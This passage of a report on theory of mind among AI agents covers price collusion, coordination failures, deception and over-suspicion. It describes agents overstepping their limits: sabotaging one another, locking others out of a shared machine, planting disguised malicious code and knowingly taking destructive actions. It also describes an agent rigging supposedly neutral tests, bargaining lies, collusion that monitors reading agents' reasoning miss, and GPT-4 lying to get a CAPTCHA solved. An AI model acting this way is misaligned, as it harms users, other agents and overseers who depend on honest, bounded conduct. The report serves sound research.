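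New competitors weaken the punishment because each seller has a smaller share of the profit to lose. Going from three sellers to four raises the threshold in the simple Bertrand game from 0.67 to 0.75. Idowu and colleagues give the example of Free Mobile, whose entry into the French market in 2012 pushed three established companies to introduce the cheap brands they had avoided.

Regulators or platforms can also penalize high prices directly to make them less profitable. In a simulation that Idowu and colleagues cite, a penalty for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated collusion among Q-learning programs. In practice, a developer could escape a bad record by releasing a slightly altered agent under a new name. Idowu and colleagues also suggest immunity for the first agent that reports a collusive scheme, but agents that have only learned to avoid price cuts may have nothing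 to report.

Penalties depend on monitoring. According to *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026), which compared nine language models, reading what the agents write is not enough. The model whose written reasoning best matched its pricing still charged more than the competitive price. Agents may also describe threats they never carry out. In Tran and Yu's tests, several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

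Monitoring prices reveals the harm to customers but not its cause, which determines the right remedy. Hiding rivals' prices can weaken a cartel that relies on punishment, but it won't help if a seller charges too much out of habit. When Tran and Yu changed only the currency unit, several of their models priced differently relative to the competitive and monopoly prices, which suggests such a habit. A regulator can distinguish punishment from habit by forcing price cuts, but this requires copies of the agents and a realistic simulation of their market.

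## What goes wrong when agents model others too poorly

Agents that barely anticipate each other can harm everyone involved, starting with the people they work for. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, calls this deficient theory of mind and illustrates it with an imaginary retailer. One agent forecasts that demand for retro games consoles will rise by 300%. A second agent orders a huge stock on the assumption that prices will stay the same, while a third raises the price by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive. The ordering and pricing agents each respond sensibly to the forecast, but neither considers how the other will respond.

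Reid and colleagues distinguish two related problems. In a communication failure, the message doesn't get through or means something different to each side. For example, an engineering agent reports that an electrical substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and a publicity agent tells residents to use power as normal. The other problem is mixed motives. For example, two agents understand each other well enough but have different goals. One has to keep products in stock, and the other has to keep spending on stock low. When the second requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

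These problems need different remedies. Telling an agent what its co-player will do can fix a prediction failure, and a clear message can fix a communication failure, but a conflict of motives may remain after both.

### Acting as if alone

The crudest mistake is to plan as if there were no other agents. The agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment seem to have made this mistake when they sent 2.4 million requests and got only 117 jobs accepted.

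Better predictions might not have helped, though. Suppose the system picks among the requests at random and sending an extra one takes almost no effort. An agent that foresees the flood of requests does best by adding its own, because holding back only reduces its share. The agents needed an agreement, such as a rule for taking turns, and they had no other way to coordinate. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can settle on such rules, but notes that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate.

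Agents can also hold back too much. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers, each with an agent that ran jobs overnight on a shared budget too small for all the jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent that served all the researchers achieved 64%. Communication helped, since teams that couldn't exchange messages achieved only 7%.

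Larger teams were especially passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in teams of four took any action, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. When the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value, teams of four and eight now did better than the single agent. The members could evidently run the jobs and exchange messages, but none had set priorities for the group.

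### Mistaking a conflict for hostility

An agent may notice the others but misjudge what they want. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite a program on a shared machine in a new programming language. Each copy was assigned a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

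With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They locked each other out of the shared machine, shut down each other's programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds:

- **Force:** one agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to take any further part.
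- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

Mythos 5, the most capable model in the experiment, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a commentary on the experiment by the software company Hyrax, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force, which leaves about 40% for passivity, truces and unsettled conflicts combined. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

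The agents correctly inferred that somebody was undoing their work but misjudged the reason. Both a hostile co-player and one with different instructions would undo it, and if they are equally likely to, the interference is no evidence of hostility. High-order reasoning can also produce false suspicion, but these agents overlooked an ordinary explanation that they could have discovered by asking one question. Their retaliation then made the mistake harder to correct, because it gave the others a real reason to fight back.

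In many of the successful runs, the agents eventually recognised that they had conflicting instructions. They apologised in notes to each other, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

### Did thinking about other minds bring the truces?

Anthropic suspects that a truce requires agents to consistently consider what the others think and how they will react, and to have the judgement to stop and defer to a human when their instructions are unclear. It blames the continued escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeated failure to consider the goals of others.

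This is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of theory of mind. The models differ in many other ways, and a model that is simply quicker to stop and ask a human would also reach more truces. Because copies tend to make identical choices, a slight leaning towards peace in one model could lead all three agents to choose it. A better test would run the same model with and without an instruction to work out what the other agents' users want. Pairing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.6 would also help, since a truce needs everyone's consent.

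Some of the sabotage also required a fairly good model of the rival. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its program as a competitor's so that the competitor would leave it alone. It could predict what its rival would do without considering the rival's reasons. The more capable Mythos models often succeeded in locking the others out before they made peace. In one run, Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, noted that a lockout might harm real colleagues, but still considered it because the conflict might otherwise never end.

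A truce doesn't always come from goodwill, either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test whose version performed best and let the winner keep the program. The agent using the Rust language looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. This is planning theory of mind, and it got the losing agents to concede. They also abandoned their own users' instructions, so the truce may have disappointed those users.

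### Losing track of what others know

Even agents that share a goal can fail because they are wrong about what their partners know or have already done. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an online role-playing game. Teams of 3 to 20 agents had 25 to 55 rounds to complete tasks such as making a magic staff. One agent might have to cut the wood, another turn it into sticks and a third assemble the staff. Each agent saw only its own surroundings and the team's chat.

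The best of the four main models, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52% of the 100 tasks. Its results in other conditions help to separate the causes of failure:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No messages, but a plan written by people | 17.6% |
| No messages and no shared plan | 22.9% |
| One agent with all the roles and items | 28.6% |
| Ordinary team with messages | 52.0% |
| Team coordinated by an agent that sees every message | 60.0% |

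Communication clearly mattered, even when agents had a good plan. Without messages, agents could not tell whether a teammate had finished its part, and some waited for steps that never happened. The evidence that the plan did harm is weaker. Judging by the percentages, some conditions seem to have used only about 35 tasks, which would make the difference between the first two rows about two tasks.

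Shu and colleagues also sorted 61 faulty messages by type. Of these, 37.7% were out of date or redundant, such as asking whether a teammate had the sticks yet after the teammate had already made the staff. The researchers think the likely cause is a wrong idea of the other agents' states, which would mean that poor prediction led to the bad communication. Another 16.4% involved confusion about roles, including requests to the wrong agent.

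More messages didn't necessarily help. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 per task and completed 36% of the tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash sent 11. Even the team with the coordinator that could see everything failed 40% of the time, so much of the difficulty was probably long-range planning rather than understanding teammates. The main models were small or old by late 2026 standards, so the 52% figure is weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

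Sometimes the information an agent needs is in a message it hasn't read. Paliskara and colleagues had agents place group food orders and book lodgings, where one user's request affected everyone else. They found that blocking an order until the agent had read its messages fixed more failed orders than running the task again, even though it required no deeper reasoning about the partner.

### Trusting too much and too little

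A message is useful only if its reader knows how far to trust it. Anthropic tested this with a listener that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it could not see. Four scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports.

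The more often the scout lied, the worse the listeners chose routes, but newer models resisted the lies better. Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The researchers compared the models with two simple rules, one that trusts every report and one that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Since the second rule is enough to handle the lies, the listeners that did badly had enough information but failed to treat a contradiction as evidence about the scout that sent the report.

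The hidden-profile test requires the opposite kind of judgement. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as job candidates, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, but individual agents also hold private facts that together favour the right one. To succeed, agents must realise that their private information matters and mention it, and the others must believe it despite the apparent consensus.

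Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing one coin for the whole group. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case, so the agents could weigh the evidence when they had it. We can't tell from the vote alone whether the groups failed at communication, because agents didn't mention their private facts, or at trust, because the others heard those facts and dismissed them.

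Making agents more suspicious would help with the lying scout but make the hidden-profile test harder. For example, the facts everyone knows might favour option A over option B by 4 to 1 before one agent reports a new fact in favour of B. An honest agent would make this report with probability 0.8 if B is better and 0.04 if A is better, while an unreliable agent would make it half the time in either case. A listener that thinks there is a 5% chance the source is unreliable now gives B a probability of 76% and switches to B. A listener that puts that chance at 50% gives B only 38% and stays with A. Switching is the better choice if the report is honest, but the worse one if it is a lie.

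No general level of suspicion suits both cases, so a listener needs evidence about the particular source. In the scout test, the listener gets it by comparing reports. Human institutions help in other ways. Liars risk their reputations, and courts give less weight to a witness with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. Anthropic points out that agents have no equivalent yet. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that it had become better at judging when to trust, since a model that had only become more suspicious should have done worse in the hidden-profile groups.

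### When a better prediction would not help

In some situations, an agent could know exactly what its co-player will do and still make a choice that harms them both. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns known AI risks into 1,535 high-stakes stories, each structured as a simple game. In one story, a prisoner's dilemma, two rival countries must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons.

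Fifteen models made one choice per story, without communicating, and the researchers combined each model's choices for the two sides. The pair missed the outcome with the highest total payoff in 39% of cases. Results varied by game:

| Game | Best joint outcome reached | What each side has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | Cooperate although defecting pays more |
| Battle of the sexes | 47% | Settle on one option when each side prefers a different one |
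| Stag hunt | 57% | Take a risk that pays only if the other side does too |
| Chicken | 77% | Give way although the other side may take advantage |
| Coordination | 80% | Choose the same option |
| No conflict | 100% | Nothing, since the interests agree |

When agents fail to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, it is mainly because they lack a motive to, since predicting the other player more accurately gives them no selfish reason to cooperate. Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 98% of the prisoner's dilemma stories, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. When given only the payoffs, without a story, the models defected about 91% of the time on average. The best response was the same with or without the story, so the story changed how much weight the models gave to harming others.

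Consistent with this, Cobben and colleagues found that, across four models, written reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was 27 percentage points more common in cases that ended badly. This is only a correlation, and it may partly reflect differences between the models. By contrast, prediction and communication matter more in the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes, because each side needs to know what the other will choose.

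The study also tested whether adding text to the stories would improve the results. A trusted mediator that gave each side a private recommendation worked best, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 points from an average of 62% across the six models tested. But in chicken, messages raised the share of crashes from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. If each driver is told that the other will swerve, and neither considers how the other will respond to being told the same, both go straight and crash.

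### Having the knowledge and not using it

Anthropic concludes that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus may be wrong, but that the models lack a disposition to act on this without prompting. Similarly, o1-preview rarely asked about a target's mind but used the answers well once researchers made it choose between asking and telling. Models can also fail to act on morally relevant knowledge. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that its internal workings indicate that it is aware of crossing a line as it does so.

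The clearest experimental evidence comes from Paliskara and colleagues' simulated clinic. Urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, each with their own agent, and the agents had to move a routine appointment to make room. In half of the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent were spread across two to five calls. Teams of Opus 5 agents dealt successfully with 70% of urgent patients in these scenarios, compared with 85% for a single agent that took every call. Yet in 80% of the cases the teams missed, some agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57% the agent responsible had them when it took its last action. The responsible agent often looked for a free slot on a later day instead of moving a routine patient.

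The researchers then gave every agent three instructions: never replace a same-day visit with an alternative, act on information from other callers, and book before the call ends. Across all the scenarios, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, which shows that the agents could already do the job. Other sets of instructions with the same strict booking rule worked about as well for Opus 5, so its main problem was probably reluctance to move a routine appointment rather than neglect of other minds.

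Sonnet 5 had more trouble with information. Of the patients it missed in the scattered cases, only 47% ever had all their facts with one agent. Its success rate across all the scenarios rose from 65.3% to 91.8% with the full set of instructions. It rose only to 82.9% when the researchers replaced the instruction about information from other callers with advice to look once and then act.

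## How better modelling enables deception

An agent that predicts others well can mislead them on purpose, which goes beyond the accidental harm caused by poor prediction. It can work out what a co-player will conclude from each of its possible actions, then choose the action that will cause the mistake most useful to it. This works best when the agent reasons one order deeper than the co-player.

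An order-1 seller infers what a buyer wants by watching what the buyer does. An order-2 buyer can run the same calculation in advance for each action it might take. The seller can't anticipate this because it considers only order-0 buyers, which choose without thinking about what a seller will infer. It would have to be an order-3 agent to consider an order-2 buyer, so it interprets every deceptive move as an honest move by an order-0 buyer.

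A deceiver needs beliefs about other agents' beliefs. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) gives the example of a player who is secretly on the red team, can see a general, and is considering a move that only a red player who saw the general would make. The move reveals the player's team if a blue player knows that the red player can see the general, but otherwise the deception may succeed. To choose well, the red player has to consider what the blue player believes about them.

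### A formal definition

People can also create false impressions by accident, so Alon and colleagues set three conditions for a deceptive policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions:

- The policy pays the deceiver at least as well as any other: V(deceptive policy) ≥ V(any other policy), where V is the total reward it expects.
- The policy installs a false belief. For some set of rounds, P(false type | history) ≥ P(true type | history), where P is the probability that the victim gives to each type of co-player.
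- The victim ends up with less than it expected: actual reward − expected reward < 0.

The third condition is a substitute for comparing the victim's reward with what it would have earned if it had reasoned deeply enough to recognise the deception. That comparison would be ideal, but the victim can't calculate it. The two comparisons can disagree, since a victim may earn less than it expected and still do better than it would have against an honest co-player.

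The false belief can also concern what the deceiver thinks. For example, a foe may pose as a friend and also lead the victim to believe that the foe considers the victim a friend.

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, the later version of the study, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) add a fourth condition, that the victim must not notice the deception. In their framework, this requires the deceiver to be of a higher order than the victim. They conclude that deception requires theory of mind, but with this condition the definition nearly guarantees that conclusion. The definition is also so broad that it covers an order-1 receiver in the ultimatum game that refuses offers so that an order-0 sender will raise them. Such a sender has no model of the receiver to falsify, and most people would call this hard bargaining.

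### Posing as a random sender

The same game also contains a clearer case of deception. In each of its 12 rounds, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money. Alon and colleagues count levels from −1, so their level −1 senders are of order 0 here, their level 0 receiver is of order 1, and their level 1 sender is of order 2.

As before, the order-1 receiver expects either a random sender, whose offers it should always accept, or one of two threshold senders, which raise their offers after a refusal. Both threshold senders open with offers close to zero, but one must keep at least 0.1 of the money and the other at least 0.5.

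An order-2 sender therefore opens with a fairly high offer to pass as random. For example, a random sender offers 0.6 one time in eleven, and a threshold sender does so one time in a thousand. If the receiver began with a probability of one third for each type, it now assigns 98% to the random type. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The long run of low offers that follows cannot rule out the random type, because a random sender is just as likely to produce that sequence as any other, though a person might find it suspicious. In the simulations, the receiver considered the random type most likely throughout the game.

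On average, the deceptive sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when its threshold was 0.1, and 70% more when it was 0.5.

A simplified example shows why the generous opening is worth its cost to the sender. If the sender offers 0.6 once and 0.1 in each of the other eleven rounds, it earns 10.3 and the receiver earns 1.7. The receiver had expected about 6, because it took the offers to be random, with an average of 0.5. Had it recognised a strategic sender, it might have refused offers of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then accepted 0.5 in each of the remaining eight rounds, leaving both players with 4. Deception therefore costs the receiver 2.3, but it would count as an improvement if judged only by the combined total, which rises from 8 to 12 because no money is lost to refusals.

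The trick works because the receiver's list of possible types includes the random type, so adding types to the list can also give a deceiver more to imitate. Alon and colleagues point out that removing the random type would not prevent deception, because a deceiver can imitate any other type if the victim's response to it suits the deceiver better. They found the same sequence of a false belief followed by exploitation in a purely competitive game where only one player knew the payoffs.

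### Feigning interest

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) studied how deception changes the behaviour of a buyer and a seller as they reason more deeply, in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*. In their game, an apple and an orange lie at opposite ends of a maze. The buyer walks to one of them and eats it, earning its value minus the distance. The seller sees this choice and knows the distances, but not how much the buyer values each fruit. The seller then sets prices for a second apple and orange. The buyer buys one, earning its value minus its price, and the seller earns the price. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

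Suppose the buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, and must walk nine steps to reach the orange or one to reach the apple. Ignoring random slips, an honest buyer walks to the orange and earns 0.5. An order-1 seller infers that only a buyer who values oranges at 9 or more would do this, so it charges just under 9 for the next orange, and the buyer earns about 0.5 again. An order-2 buyer eats the apple instead and loses 0.5. The seller then has little idea which fruit the buyer prefers and charges about 5 for either, so the buyer earns 4.5 on the orange. By feigning interest in the apple, the buyer gives up 1 point in the first stage and gains 4 in the last.

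The researchers again counted from −1:

| Level in the study | Order | Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | Buyer | Chooses honestly at each stage |
| 0 | 1 | Seller | Takes the buyer's choice at face value |
| 1 | 2 | Buyer | Feigns interest in a nearby fruit it wants less |
| 2 | 3 | Seller | Ignores the choice when feigning is cheap |
| 3 | 4 | Buyer | Finds only small further tricks |

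The order-3 seller knows that an order-2 buyer would take an apple one step away whichever fruit it preferred, so it ignores the choice and charges the same for both fruits. When the nearer fruit is farther away, feigning a preference for it takes more walking, so the seller gives the choice more weight but still discounts it. If the buyer walks to the farther fruit, the seller takes this as very strong evidence that the buyer wants it.

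Mutual information measures how much the buyer's choice reveals about its preferences. In the example, if every possible valuation is equally likely, an honest buyer takes the orange one time in ten. Its choice then carries 0.47 bits of information, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The order-2 buyer always takes the apple, so its choice carries no information.

Both sides can lose from this. The seller gets 5 for an orange that it could have sold for nearly 9. The buyer gains from the lower price, but it has to keep eating unwanted apples even after the seller stops believing the pretence, because walking to the orange would bring back the high price. The price only transfers money between them, so the wasted first choice lowers their combined gain from 10 to 9. If the seller could also use the information to stock more of what the buyer likes, both would lose that benefit too.

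Each of these agents only maximised its own payoff. Nobody programmed them to hide their preferences or distrust each other, whereas some earlier researchers had rewarded agents for concealing their intentions.

### Why shared goals change the result

Alon and colleagues attribute the deception to theory of mind combined with conflicting interests. If the seller wanted to give the buyer the best possible deal, a buyer using the same order-2 reasoning would go straight to the orange, because that would show the seller most clearly what the buyer wanted.

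*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) uses this contrast to test models that process both images and text. An agent that models its observer's beliefs should make its gestures and expressions as easy to read as possible in a cooperative task and give misleading cues in a competitive one. An agent that doesn't model the observer approaches the box with the reward even when the two are competing.

Deception is hard to avoid in mixed-motive games because a player that ignores its co-player loses the gains from cooperation. In a purely competitive game, a player can use a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever its opponent does. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, a receiver that refuses every offer is safe from deception but earns nothing. The deceiver exploits the receiver's need to accept some offers.

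### From small games to language models

*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) divides the possible harms into those to users and those that arise among agents. A model that infers a user's beliefs and habits from ordinary conversation could invade the user's privacy or help a fraudster personalise a scam. It might also gain unwarranted trust by seeming human, or mislead the people who test it. Agents with better theory of mind might exploit each other, escalate conflicts more effectively, or collude in secret.

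Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, is also concerned about deception that users would struggle to detect, such as leaving out a fact or subtly playing on their emotions. A model could also tell people what they like to hear, even when that works against what they want in the long run. For example, a voter who wants to find the best candidate may still prefer answers that confirm a prejudice. If only some people had assistants that negotiate well, the others would be at a disadvantage. Street also describes benefits. A person who asks for help with a tax return may want an adviser, an explanation or a completed form, and an assistant is more useful if it can tell which.

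Street warns that people might not be able to follow a model that reasons beyond five "orders of intentionality". That scale counts "I think that you think" as two, so five on it is order 4 in this report. In the buyer and seller study, the order-2 buyer had already found most of the available tricks, so the study gives little reason to think that a deceiver would need to reason that deeply.

Both papers describe what could happen but don't measure how much theory of mind contributes to deception. *Readable Minds* (2026) comes closer with an experiment on language models playing poker. The experiment varied whether the agents had a memory and whether they had expert knowledge of poker, with five runs of each of the four combinations. Only the agents with memory developed models of their opponents and based deceptions on them. Expert knowledge made the deceptions more precise but was not necessary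 for them.

This shows that memory mattered, but it is weaker evidence about theory of mind. The researchers counted deceptions based on a model of the opponent, which an agent without such a model cannot produce by definition. Memory also helps an agent in other ways, such as letting it repeat a bluff that worked before.

Models do make deceptive statements. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had five language models bargain as buyers and sellers, and scored their honesty on a scale where 2 was neutral. When one side had an information advantage, it scored between 1.01 and 1.26 on average, while the other side scored between 2.25 and 2.69. One seller, running on Claude Opus 4.7, overstated its lowest acceptable price by about a dollar.

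A seller can overstate the lowest price it will accept without knowing anything about the buyer, because people often haggle this way and language models have read about it. The smallest of the five models, with 9 billion parameters, scored 1.25 as a seller and 1.23 as a buyer, close to GPT-5.5's 1.13 and 1.26. If these lies depended on advanced theory of mind, the difference would probably be larger.

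### Other ways to deceive

Research on children provides better evidence that theory of mind helps people to deceive. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites experiments in which children who lied better also did better on theory-of-mind tasks. That correlation could have other causes, such as general intelligence, but these are less likely to explain the results of training studies. The review *Deceptive behaviour in autism* describes one in which autistic children and adolescents became better at deceiving an opponent in a game after being taught about false beliefs, compared with others who had no training.

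The same review also shows that succeeding at deception does not prove an understanding of the victim's belief. In another study, 43% of 14 autistic adolescents and adults passed a deception task, but only a third of those who passed (about two people out of six) could correctly predict where the opponent would then look. The sample is tiny, but evidently some of those who passed had found a way to win without predicting this.

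AI agents can find such shortcuts too. In what Alon and colleagues call black-box deception, an agent learns from experience which actions produce which responses, without modelling how the victim chooses them. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, learned ruses by playing against itself. Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, learned to withhold information without an explicit model of its opponents, although its designers had barred it from lying.

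Deceiving people may take even less modelling. *Inside Deception* (Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2026) examines two common methods: repeating a falsehood through several channels, and applying pressure through trust, ego, urgency or the apparent agreement of others. A scammer can send the same urgent message to a million people without modelling any of them. People also tend to assume that others are telling the truth, and they are generally poor at detecting lies. In Street's example of deception by GPT-4, the model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out programs, by claiming to have a visual impairment. This may not have required modelling that person, since visual impairment is a common reason for needing help with a CAPTCHA. The experiments in which o3 persuaded people without showing much planning theory of mind also suggest that little modelling may be needed.

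A better test would keep the deceiver's goal the same and change only what the victim knows. If the victim had seen the truth, an agent that models the victim would change its story or give up, while one that repeats a stock lie would tell it anyway. Similarly, the red player should avoid the revealing move if blue knows that red can see the general.

### Does deception start an arms race?

If a deeper reasoner can deceive a shallower one, the shallower one has a reason to reason more deeply, and then so does the deceiver. Sarkadi (2023), in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, simulated this with populations of deceivers and investigators in which more successful strategies spread. Investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them, which led to a cycle where each side dominated in turn. Sarkadi concludes that theory of mind serves both deception and the defence against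 it.

Alon, by contrast, reports that agents with deeper theory of mind were better at seeing through bluffs but also tended to see intentions in random or harmless behaviour, and did worse as a result. In the buyer and seller study, the order-3 seller was so sceptical that the order-4 buyer had very little to gain, which suggests another limit. That result may depend on the game, which lets the buyer mislead through only one choice.

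*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2020) analyses populations in which more sophisticated individuals can sometimes deceive simpler ones about their preferences and intentions, but incur a cost for the extra cognition. Under some further assumptions, an outcome that is efficient for the group is stable only if the gain to a player from departing from it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, that gain is 2 points. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) finds that strategies with limited reasoning can flourish under natural selection, provided that the players sometimes make reasoning mistakes and are tempted by larger gains later.

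Sarkadi and Alon can both be right, because the value of deeper reasoning depends on how common deceivers are. Suppose deeper reasoning saves an agent 5 points when it meets a deceiver, loses it 1 point when it meets an honest partner and wrongly distrusts them, and uses computation equivalent to 0.5 points in either case. It is then worthwhile only if more than a quarter of partners are deceivers. When deceivers are common, investigators benefit from reasoning more deeply. If they make deception rare, the same depth mostly leads them to suspect honest partners, and shallower agents that trust others do better until deceivers become common again.

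## What goes wrong when agents read too much into others

An agent that reasons deeply enough to catch a deceiver may also find deception where there is none. This is over-mentalising, which means attributing intentions or strategy to behaviour that has none, or less than assumed. Deep reasoning can also lead two agents that want the same outcome to make clashing choices, even when neither falsely suspects the other. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory of mind into two steps. An agent first decides whether to reason about another mind and how deeply, which is where both failures begin, and then infers what that mind contains.

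*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example of over-mentalising. Someone waves to a friend in the street, and the friend doesn't wave back. The friend may not have seen the wave, or may have seen it and ignored it. A more suspicious person might conclude that the friend followed them there to upset them by pretending not to notice. All three explanations fit, but each assumes more planning by the friend than the one before.

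### A trick the sender never played

Alon and colleagues simulated a 12-round ultimatum game in which an order-2 sender can pose as a random one and then make low offers. They added an order-3 receiver that knows this trick. The extra level of reasoning helps the receiver against a deceptive sender. The receiver poses as a more demanding type by refusing low offers, and a sender that wants to keep at least half of the money raises its offers.

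A receiver that watches for deception can misjudge a sender that really is random, because random offers look just like a deceiver's attempt to seem random. Deceptive senders in the simulation opened with offers between 0.1 and 0.4. Suppose they choose each of those four offers equally often, while a random sender chooses equally among eleven offers from 0 to 1. A receiver that initially thinks both types equally likely will be 73% sure of a deceiver after a fairly kind opening offer of 0.4. On average, the order-3 receiver took five rounds to recognise a random sender, and the order-1 receiver took two.

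Both sides can lose from this suspicion. If the receiver tries to pressure an unresponsive sender by refusing an offer of 0.3, the receiver loses 0.3 and the sender loses 0.7. In an earlier ten-round version, Alon and colleagues found that the order-3 receiver lost money against a random sender.

The order-3 receiver also did badly against the order-0 threshold senders, which open with offers close to zero and raise them only after a refusal. It considers only random and order-2 senders, and an order-2 sender would not open so low, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random and accepts its offers, which stay low. Because the receiver hardly ever refuses, it doesn't see the sender raise its offers and gets no evidence that the sender isn't random.

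In the earlier example, the offers rise from 0.1 to 0.5 over four refusals. A receiver that always accepts earns 1.2 instead of 4, and the sender earns 10.8 instead of 4. Only the receiver loses here, although Alon later wrote that over-mentalising harms both the individual and the group.

This receiver is paranoid in the sense that it is so prepared for a complicated strategy that it misses a simple one, and it ends up accepting almost anything. The true type is again missing from the agent's list, because the researchers assumed that an order-3 agent never considers a strategic sender below order 2. The agents in de Weerd and colleagues' negotiation game could have corrected this mistake, because they drop to a lower order when that predicts better.

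Alon and colleagues also tested strategic agents that all choose much more erratically. The order-3 receiver then mistook a random sender for an order-2 sender that had modest demands and was making unintended errors. It still overestimated the sender's depth, but no longer suspected a trick. They conclude that ambiguous behaviour produces suspicion only when the observer thinks it is deliberate.

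### Does this explain paranoia in people?

In the simulation, an agent can reach paranoid-looking conclusions by reasoning correctly from a wrong assumption about how deeply its partner reasons. Alon and colleagues suggest that paranoia in people may likewise come from applying too much strategic reasoning to sincere behaviour, rather than from poor theory of mind. They did not test people, but they propose an experiment in which participants would play against programs with different orders of theory of mind. If their suggestion is right, people prone to paranoia should reason too deeply about simple partners but do as well as anyone else against deceptive ones.

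Most people seem able to adjust how deeply they reason about others. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026), people played a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs of orders 0, 1 and 2, with 40 rounds at each order. More than 95% of participants could adapt their depth, and about 80% did so successfully against all three. Over-mentalising in people would therefore have to be a failure to adjust, and the simulation builds in that failure without explaining it.

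A simpler explanation is that some people expect harm from the start. *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention* describes an experiment in which participants judged the motives of a player who had decided how to allocate money. Those with higher paranoia scores were more likely to suspect harmful intentions, even when harming others cost the player money. Someone who reasoned carefully about the player's incentives should have become less suspicious in that case. A low threshold for detecting threats therefore fits the result better than excessively deep reasoning about others does.

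### Suspicion and charity in language models

Language models read both too much and too little into others. In *WOLF (2025)*, they played 100 games of Werewolf, in which hidden werewolves try to eliminate the villagers. Players' average suspicion was 53.3% for werewolves and 48% to 50% for ordinary villagers. Players often mistook a villager's caution for deception, but they had good reason to be wary, since speakers labelled 69.4% of their own statements as deceptive.

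By contrast, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that models judged a whistleblower's motives more charitably than people did. In its written answers, the model they studied rarely suggested that the whistleblower felt ill will toward the colleague involved, but it readily did so when the story gave a reason for it. Wu and Shi also estimated motives from the models' internal states. Ratings for self-interest and intent to harm matched these estimates, but ratings for duty and concern for others were higher, so some of the charity appeared only in the answers.

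Models seem to become suspicious in games where they are told to expect liars, but not in workplace stories. False suspicion doesn't require deep reasoning. When conflicting instructions caused interference, for example, Anthropic's agents mistook it for sabotage.

### Two cars on a narrow road

A mismatch in reasoning depth can cause failure even when both agents have good intentions and each knows the other does. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road and must pass on different sides, left and right as seen by one bystander. An order-0 driver ignores the other driver's reasoning and goes left. An order-1 driver expects this and goes right. An order-2 driver expects an order-1 driver to go right, so it goes left. An order-0 driver and an order-2 driver therefore collide, as do any two drivers of the same order.

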